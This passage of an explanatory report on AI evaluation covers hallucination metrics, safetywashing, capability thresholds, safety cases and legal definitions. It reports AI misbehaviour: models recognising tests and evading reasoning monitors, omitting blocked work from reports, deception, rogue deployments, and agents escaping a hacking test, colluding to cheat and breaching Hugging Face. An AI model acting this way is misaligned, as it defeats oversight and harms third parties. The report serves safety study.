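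That instruction matters because most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. A model that always guesses will score higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and developers who train for high scores will encourage guessing.

Another AI model grades each response. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ the number that are only partly correct, $i$ the number that are incorrect and $n$ the number of questions the model declines, then

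$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+n} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+n} \qquad \text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+n}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, and the other gives 4 wrong answers and declines 36. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but their hallucination rates are 60% and 10%, and their index scores are 36 and 56.

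Autumn 2026 provides real cases of the same kind. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from around the start of November, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, at 68%, and an index score of 46. Those two figures imply that about 22 of every 100 answers were wrong. Since 32 of every 100 were not correct, its hallucination rate was roughly 22/32, or 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index score, 54, with a hallucination rate of only 11%. Solving

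$$c - 0.11\,(100 - c) = 54$$

gives an accuracy of about 59%. Carbon knew less than Fable 5.1 but was more reliable, because it usually declined to answer when it did not know. The lowest hallucination rate belonged to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%.

OpenAI's newest models are closer to Fable 5.1 in this respect. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, both at maximum effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra.

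The two quantities can also improve together. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen by four points. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so its September and November figures are not comparable and do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor.

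Figures published separately can still be combined, as the index already does. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the 2025 study. The firm's broader Intelligence Index, a single score for overall ability, also includes both figures. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that score and avoiding hallucination 5%. With those weights, a model can offset a 20-point rise in its hallucination rate by gaining 10 points in accuracy, so a hospital choosing a model to answer questions about drug doses should look at the separate figures.

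### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers had earlier worried that many safety tests were really measuring general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on dozens of models. They combined each model's results on standard capability benchmarks into one general score, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the general score.

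For $n$ models without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places, $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$. A correlation that high would mean that a developer could improve its safety ranking just by building a more capable model.

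Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including tests of moral knowledge and a popular test of truthfulness. Others did not, such as measures of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sometimes the result depended on the formula used. One common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified also rewards correct answers, and it rose with capability. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, was much less closely related to capability. Ren and colleagues called the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and recommended that researchers report how strongly any new safety test correlates with capability.

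A high correlation does not prove that a test measures only capability. The companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case both scores would rise together for different reasons. A correlation near zero does not prove that a test is good either, since random scores would also produce one. But the warning was justified for anyone who cited a rising score as evidence that safety research was working.

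Two later groups of researchers designed measures that take account of what a model can do, which the older truthfulness tests generally did not. Jackson and colleagues found that general intelligence did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. In their 2025 results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Everitt and colleagues likewise found no strong relationship between the skills of the models they tested and how fully the models used those skills.

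### Changes with instructions and training

Capability scores also depend on test conditions, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness changed. Propensities change more easily, because a single sentence can reverse them. In the study by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, models responded strongly to system prompts, so the figure for risk aversion describes a model together with its instructions. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model usually writes its own system prompt, so the model developer's measurements may not apply to the product.

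Training changes tendencies more permanently, but it is hard to know how widely the changes apply. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Anthropic models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test made of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice differs from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

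When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. The model had learned how to behave in that kind of case, so the score was no longer a good measure of its behaviour elsewhere.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic in a note on the priorities of the company's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who had also found training that did not carry over. Evaluators therefore have good reason to withhold some tests from the people who train the model, and to include situations that look quite different from the training material.

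### Models that recognise a test

Keeping a test secret does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the November models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes a finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

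A model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if it can recognise them, although recognising a test is not itself misbehaviour and may not change how the model behaves. Suppose a model tries to open unauthorised files in 100 of every million ordinary tasks, recognises 20% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers will see a rate of 80 per million. If its successor misbehaves in 150 of every million ordinary tasks but recognises 60% of tests, and again never misbehaves in those, testers will see 60 per million and wrongly conclude that the successor misbehaves less often.

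OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These omissions probably reflect a real tendency, because a model has little reason to look less honest in a test than it is. The similar scores are slightly less reassuring when they come from a model that is better than its predecessor at recognising tests.

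Evaluators can respond by making tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Real requests contain untidy details that invented scenarios often lack, so this kind of simulation should give a better estimate of a model's average behaviour, though not of its worst.

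### Whether the separation is ever clean

A sceptic could conclude that none of these measurements isolates a propensity. On AA-Omniscience, for example, a model can decline the questions it cannot answer correctly only if it can identify them, which is itself a skill. A model with high confidence in a wrong answer is following its instructions when it gives that answer.

Lucky guesses also distort the figures. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, guesses at 25 of the others and gets five of those right. Its accuracy is 55%, which overstates its knowledge. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 45, or 44%, which understates how often it guesses, since it guessed at half of the questions it did not know.

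The measure of goal-directedness has a similar weakness, because it relies on an estimate of capability that itself depends on how hard the system tried. This problem arises because capability is defined as what a system would succeed at if it tried. The sceptic argues that if neither capability nor goal-directedness can be observed without assumptions about the other, giving a separate number for each creates a false impression of precision.

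The premises are correct, but the conclusion is too strong. A car's fuel consumption always depends on both the car and the driver. Engineers can still compare cars by using the same driver on the same route, and compare drivers by lending them the same car. AI testers do much the same when they choose questions that every model can answer, or change only the instructions. Such comparisons hold under the test conditions, and anyone applying them elsewhere has to check that the conditions are similar.

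Testers can also reduce the overlap with further measurements, such as asking a model how confident it is in each answer to find out why it gives wrong ones. If it reports 95% confidence in answers that are mostly wrong, it lacks knowledge of its own limits. If it reports 20% and answers anyway, despite the instruction to decline, it tends to guess. A developer would need to improve the first model's calibration, but get the second to act on the uncertainty it already represents.

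The sceptic's objection is stronger for tendencies that a model cannot yet act on. A model that cannot navigate a computer network will not break into the company's payroll server, whatever its inclinations, and its clumsy attempts may look like ordinary errors. Easy questions don't help, because no easy version of the act is certain to trigger the same inclination. Evaluators would have to repeat the measurement whenever a new model gained the relevant skill, and they could predict little from an earlier model's clean record.

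## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the thresholds built on them

Companies that train the most capable models face this difficulty with every release. Most respond by testing for dangerous skills first and looking closely at tendencies only once those skills appear. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do something that would cause severe harm. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards.

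### Whether a model could and whether it would

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, divided evaluations into two kinds, and most companies still use this division. Dangerous-capability evaluations would show whether a model could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and "alignment evaluations" would show whether it had the propensity to.

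One example of a capability test is the game Make-me-say, in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The tester assigns the goal, so a high score is evidence of skill at manipulation but not of an inclination towards it. An alignment evaluation would test whether a model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power or resists being shut down.

Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than dangerous-capability evaluations. For example, a model's statement that it does not mind being switched off is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. They therefore proposed that, in the meantime, developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its own aims were bad. To release such a model, a developer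 would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it would behave as intended.

Current practice keeps this division and adds a third category, opportunity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against efforts to find and stop it.

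Companies have been slower to require assurance about how models behave. When Anthropic published a trial report on sabotage by its summer 2025 models, it explained that its safety policy had so far been applied mainly to human misuse. Its commitments about harm caused by a model's own behaviour applied only to future models.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for a hypothetical developer, contains a threshold precise enough to work through in detail. METR offers the template as an illustration and does not claim that its safeguards are sufficient.

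The evaluators begin with a threat scenario in which criminals use a model instead of skilled people to carry out damaging cyberattacks, at no greater cost than hiring experts. The template turns this scenario into a testable threshold, which a model crosses if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

Suppose the evaluators then build 60 practice networks as tasks, each with a hidden file for the model to retrieve, and pay experts to attempt them to find out how long each one takes. These tasks stand in for the real crime but leave out choosing a victim, collecting a ransom and avoiding the police, so the evaluators have to argue that a model good at the tasks would also be useful to criminals.

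The evaluators then try to bring out the model's full ability, as the EU's code of practice requires. In the first round, the model gets one attempt at each challenge and no tools. They fit the curve that METR uses for time horizons and get a horizon of three hours. With $\beta = 1$, that implies a 27% success rate on eight-hour challenges. In the second round, they let the model run programs, keep notes and start again after a failure, which raises its horizon to six hours and its expected success rate on the eight-hour challenges to 43%.

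Repeated attempts can matter even more than tools. If a model finds a way into a network in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A hacker can easily tell which attempt worked, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

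A score of 43% is below the threshold, but not safely below it. If 20 of the challenges took about eight hours and the model solved nine of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly models' time horizons double on METR's own tasks. At that rate, successors to a model with a six-hour horizon would reach eight hours in about six weeks.

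Developers add a safety margin and test repeatedly. METR's template calls for lighter tests each time the effective training computation doubles, after each later stage of training, and before a model gets new tools. Anthropic's policy once specified a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure.

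Once a model reaches the threshold in METR's template, the developer has to protect its weights against theft by most attackers and check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. The template never requires anyone to know whether the model would hack a network without being told to.

### Who supplies the goal

That omission is reasonable for misuse, because the criminal supplies the goal. The remaining questions are whether the model can do the work and whether the developer's safeguards can stop a determined person from using it for that work.

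The model's tendency to refuse also matters, but only as a safeguard that the criminal will try to defeat. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of requests for help with hacking. A criminal whose software rewords the request 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. An average refusal rate is therefore almost useless as evidence of safety against an attacker. An attacker who steals the weights may also be able to remove the refusals altogether by retraining the model.

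Anthropic's safeguards against weapons made with AI help do not depend on the model's goals. They include filters that screen conversations, checks on trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft.

With loss of control, nobody has to ask for the harm, so the number of attempts depends on the model's own tendencies. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

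The same skill can be dangerous in both ways. A model that finds security flaws can help an attacker break into computer systems, or can escape its own containment. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of a model's ability to spread could end with the model spreading. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its containment in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal hacking test.

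### Equal capability, different behaviour

A hypothetical company is choosing between two AI agents, A and B, for ten million internal tasks a year. Either agent may try to do harm by secretly disabling the log that records its actions. Agent A tries this in one task out of 10 million, and agent B in one out of 100,000. Both succeed in half of their attempts, and each success costs the company an average of $20 million.

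The expected harm in a year is

$$E[H] = n \times p \times s \times h$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $p$ is the probability of an attempt in each task, $s$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the harm from a success. A third agent, C, is much less skilled but tries far more often.

| Agent | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
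| A | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | $10 million |
| B | 100 | 50% | 50 | $1 billion |
| C | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $1 billion |

Agents A and B exceed a capability threshold set at a 40% success rate, so both require the same safeguards, but C falls below it. If the threshold is instead $100 million of expected harm, B and C exceed it and A does not. On these figures the second threshold is better because it separates the agents by the damage they would do.

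A few hundred trials would establish the success rates well enough, but the attempt rate is harder to measure. To show that an agent as skilled as A stays under $100 million, the company would have to establish that it makes no more than one attempt per million tasks. If testers watch $N$ tasks and see no attempts, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/N$, so they would need to watch three million tasks without seeing an attempt. The tasks would also have to resemble real work closely enough that the agent did not recognise a test.

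The capability threshold requires none of this and may still produce an acceptable result. Suppose the company must install a monitor that stops 99% of attempts whenever an agent crosses the threshold. The expected harm falls to $10 million from B and $100,000 from A, and the company doesn't have to find out which agent is which. It does pay for a monitor that A hardly needed. Agent C still runs without a monitor, which is a good reason to watch the behaviour of weaker systems as well.

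An expected-harm threshold doesn't account for how hard it is to recover from a loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 billion, but a society can recover much more easily from the $1 billion loss.

### The thresholds that companies use

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. OpenAI sets its own in its Preparedness Framework, and its *Path to Astra* explains how a model met one of them in September 2026. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold in the table comes from the framework's April 2025 version, which the company has since said it is rewriting. Google DeepMind's entries come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

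| Company | Threshold | What a model or system has to do | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Capability |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need | Capability |
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Have the access, the trust and the skill to carry out catastrophic sabotage | Capability and affordance |
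| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Capability, or observed or expected effect |
| OpenAI | Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Capability |
| OpenAI | Critical self-improvement | Work as a superhuman researcher, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Capability, or observed effect |
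| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Be able to add expected harm on a severe scale | Capability and expected effect |
| Google DeepMind | Automated research | Automate a research team's work, or substantially speed up AI progress | Capability, or observed effect |
| Google DeepMind | Instrumental reasoning | Be aware and stealthy enough that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control | Capability |

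None of these thresholds is stated in terms of behaviour. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies to any system that could plausibly commit the sabotage "if directed toward this goal", deliberately or inadvertently, even without evidence of misalignment. This is essentially the cautious rule of Shevlane and colleagues. Google DeepMind's threshold for instrumental reasoning works similarly.

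Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer should provide evidence about its behaviour, among other things. For misaligned systems, Anthropic lists evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. For automated research, it asks for a strong argument that nobody has trained the models with dangerous goals, even by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

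Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm comes closest to the calculation for agents A and B. However, it concerns the *additional* harm that a capability would make possible, so an evaluator has to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how much harm they would have done without it. Evaluators who agree on every test score could therefore still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

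The effect of a threshold also depends on what the developer must do when a model reaches it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, describes how Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but a threshold now has much less power to stop development.

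The companies' thresholds are separate from legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its obligations under laws such as the EU AI Act and, unlike its *Preparedness Framework*, depends on the training-computation thresholds in those laws. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals with California's statutory definition in a separate document.

### A failed alignment test and a forecast

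Two decisions in autumn 2026 were based on something other than a capability test. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

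Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and had released it with stronger safeguards. The company therefore released a model with a dangerous skill while holding back another that tended to misbehave. These decisions are consistent, because a filter can block a criminal's request for an attack but is much less help when an agent goes beyond an innocent request, which contains nothing suspicious to block.

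The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was in effect a threshold on behaviour, though the published capability thresholds include no threshold of that kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later, in November, provides for alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and for protection against both misuse and misalignment when the public begins to use it.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on the behaviour of its current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day before the filing, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both conclusions can be true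 because the report covered a single model rather than the trend on which the filing relied.

For the threshold in Anthropic's policy to apply, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. In its example, if ordinary progress multiplies a measure of AI development by nine in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by $9^2 = 81$. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

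Earlier evidence had been very close to the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

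Acting on a forecast makes sense for this threshold, because by the time published results show faster progress, the research behind them is months old. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it noticed a previous significant acceleration only afterwards. But acting on a forecast also means that outsiders cannot check the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models.

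Meeting the threshold triggers more scrutiny but does not imply that a model has bad aims. Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever it redacts important parts of a published risk report on such models. It also plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to look for insider threats, including from its own models.

### Safety cases

A single score rarely settles whether a model is safe enough to use, so companies increasingly write *safety cases*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines them as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those the aviation and nuclear industries produce. OpenAI wants safety documentation to come before any further frontier reinforcement learning, but calls full safety cases an aspiration because models change unexpectedly as they become more capable.

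An *inability* argument holds that a model cannot do a given harm even if it tries. For a weak model, this is the best argument available. It covers both misuse and loss of control, and it still holds if the model is stolen, provided the thief cannot add the missing skill. Anthropic accepts that a case against sabotage may at first be fairly simple and rely heavily on its models' limited abilities.

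The argument can fail quite suddenly. Suppose an act of sabotage takes ten steps, the agent has to get every one right, and it succeeds at each with independent probability $q$. Its chance of completing the act is $q^{10}$:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole act |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

A developer could reasonably say that the first agent cannot perform the act. After two rounds of ordinary improvement, the agent succeeds more often than not.

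Long before that, the evidence becomes harder to interpret. A test shows roughly where a model's ability ends if the model fails nearly every task, but if it passes them all, the test shows only that the limit is higher. Evaluators then need harder tasks, which take longer to write and more expert time to calibrate. Kinniment and colleagues report that the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its models.

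In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

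A *propensity* argument holds that the model could do the harm but will not. The evidence comes from tests that give the model a tempting opportunity, records of its ordinary work, its training data and its internal activity. A more capable model is better at recognising a test, which can undermine this evidence, although greater capability does not make the conclusion false the way it does for an inability argument. Anthropic adds that if AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence about itself.

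The argument is also narrower because it applies only to the model as its developer trained it. It offers little assurance once a thief has retrained the weights, so the developer of a very capable model still needs strong security to prevent theft, even if the model behaves very well.

A third argument, between these two, is that the model might try to cause harm but people would catch it in time. Anthropic's list of safeguards for high-stakes systems includes restricted access, code review and monitoring. Anthropic also points out that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, so a company that reliably notices sabotage has removed most of the danger. METR's report on rogue deployments used all three arguments but relied mainly on limits to what the agents could do, which METR expected to change substantially within months.

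### The case for assuming the worst

A developer that cannot establish a model's aims can follow Shevlane and colleagues and assume the aims are bad. One reason to do so is that aims are hard to measure at the rates that matter, as the three million clean tasks for agent A suggest. Another is that a thief or a malicious employee can supply the bad intention that the model lacks. A third is that some harms allow no second attempt at getting the safeguards right.

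Whether caution is worth its price depends on the stakes. Let $C$ be the cost of treating a model as dangerous and $H$ the harm that the extra safeguards would prevent if it really were. Assuming the worst pays, on average, when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{H}$$

Safeguards that cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm are worth having if the probability of that harm is above 0.5%. If they would prevent only $100 million of harm, the probability has to be above 50%. It therefore makes sense to assume the worst about weapons and sabotage, but not about an email assistant that may be too flattering.

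Most of the policy's alarms may be false even when it saves more than it costs. Suppose 20 models cross a threshold and one of them would attempt the harm. At $50 million each, the developers spend $950 million on the 19 harmless models. That is still much less than $10 billion, but their developers will complain, with some justification, and people who hear many false alarms tend to start ignoring them.

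Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024, the company concluded that the level of ability it had chosen as the threshold did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further tests. Outsiders may find it hard to tell this kind of correction from a company relaxing a rule because its models were about to reach the threshold.

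If a developer gets the same treatment for agent A as for agent B, the capability threshold also gives it no incentive to make its agents better behaved. Once every leading model has crossed the threshold, it no longer helps anyone choose between them.

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by treating the worst-case assumption as a starting point. Shevlane and colleagues recommend increasing a model's exposure to the world gradually as evidence of its safety accumulates. In the example, the company could put both agents behind the monitor and record every attempt it stops. After a year in which each agent performed ten million real tasks, the company would have seen about one attempt from A and about 100 from B. No practical test before release would have revealed this difference. The company could then give A more freedom if it had good reason to think the monitor was not missing the attempts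 that mattered most.

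## Which systems and incidents each definition covers

Whether a law covers a system depends heavily on the law's definitions. A regulator usually has to decide this before there is a long record of the system's behavior, whereas a company can watch two agents for a year before deciding how far to trust each one. Two of the six texts compared here, S. 2938 and the Sanders–Casar summary, are proposals that Congress has not passed.

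### Four cases and six texts

The cases are imaginary, but companies could build systems like all of them.

- A credit scorer uses records of several million past loans to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. A bank accepts or rejects applications based on the estimate.
- A question-answerer is a language model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. It outperforms experts in most fields, but it has no tools and does nothing between questions.
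- A shop agent runs an online shop for months at a time, ordering stock, setting prices and writing to customers. It is about as good as an average office worker at a wide mix of tasks. Its underlying model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 19 trillion tokens.
- Two purchasing agents have equal scores on every capability test, and both run on models trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. One is careful. The other often exceeds its authority, for example by spending money without permission.

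The rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$ gives about $3 \times 10^{26}$ training operations for the question-answerer and $8 \times 10^{24}$ for the shop agent's model. The question-answerer is above both the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ and the US threshold of $10^{26}$, and the shop agent's model is below both.

| Text | Credit scorer | Question-answerer | Shop agent | Purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
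| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Probably | Probably | Yes | Both |
| EU Article 3(1) | Depends on its method | Yes, once it has an interface | Yes | Both |
| EU systemic-risk tier | No | Presumed | Only if the Commission designates its model | Both presumed |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | No | Both |
| S. 2938, testing programme | No | Yes | No | Both |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | No | Arguable | No | Same answer for both |
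| Sanders–Casar summary | No | Yes | Arguable | Same answer for both |

**The federal definition.** Both the bank's system and the question-answerer have the "human-defined objectives" that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) requires, since the bank wants predictions of default and the question-answerer's users want answers. But the definition also describes AI systems as using inputs to "perceive real and virtual environments", and a loan application is not obviously an environment. The same sentence allows "machine and human-based inputs", which suggests that typed information is enough. Otherwise the definition would also exclude many chatbots.

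**Credit scoring in the EU.** The European Commission gives logistic regression, which banks have long used to score loans, as an example in its exclusion for established optimisation methods. Excluding it seems inconsistent with the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but that list applies only to software that already meets the definition in Article 3(1), so it cannot settle whether logistic regression is covered. Two banks could reject the same applicant for similar reasons but have different obligations because one used logistic regression and the other a large neural network. Both programs would have the same training objective, which is to reduce errors in predicting default.

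**The systemic-risk tier.** Under Article 52, the question-answerer's provider could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model exceptionally poses none. The model's lack of tools would help that argument, though a model that gives expert advice on weapons can be dangerous without tools. The Commission designates *models*, and it can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools. In the shop agent's case, a second company may have added the tools and the software that keeps the agent running, so the Commission would have to decide how much of the agent's independence to attribute to the model.

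Under S. 2938, the question-answerer counts as superintelligence only if someone could easily turn it into a long-running agent that can change itself. The shop agent can work for long periods, but it does not qualify because it does not match people across most tasks. The summary by Sanders and Casar requires human-level performance only across "a broad range" of tasks and does not specify which humans to compare with. If the standard is an average office worker, the shop agent could count as superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar are unlikely to want.

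The shop agent escapes SB 53 and the testing programme in S. 2938 because both count only training computation. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ for this model. If 10,000 copies each produced 100 tokens a second for a year, they would use

$$1.4 \times 10^{11} \times 100 \times 10^{4} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, more than half of what training took. None of this would count towards the thresholds. In *Position* (2025), Takayuki Osogami argues that training computation is therefore a poor measure of risk for agents whose abilities come mainly from computing done while they run. He proposes regulating agents according to how far they operate autonomously, measured by the sequences of actions they take.

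Regulators could address this problem by changing the threshold, but S. 2938 makes that difficult. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, which takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

No text classifies the two purchasing agents differently, and their behaviour matters only after they are classified. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy might record more loss of control in tests of the overreaching agent than in tests of the other. A company that follows the EU's code of practice should consider the overreaching agent's tendencies when assessing risk. In California, that agent's unauthorised spending would not normally be reportable unless the agent also deceived the developer or caused serious harm.

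### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents had to find and exploit weaknesses in software to retrieve hidden answers. They were supposed to work without internet access, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Some agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

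Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI disclosed its involvement five days later. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

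Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it is less clear whether they were pursuing a goal of their own or using forbidden means to reach the goal OpenAI had assigned.

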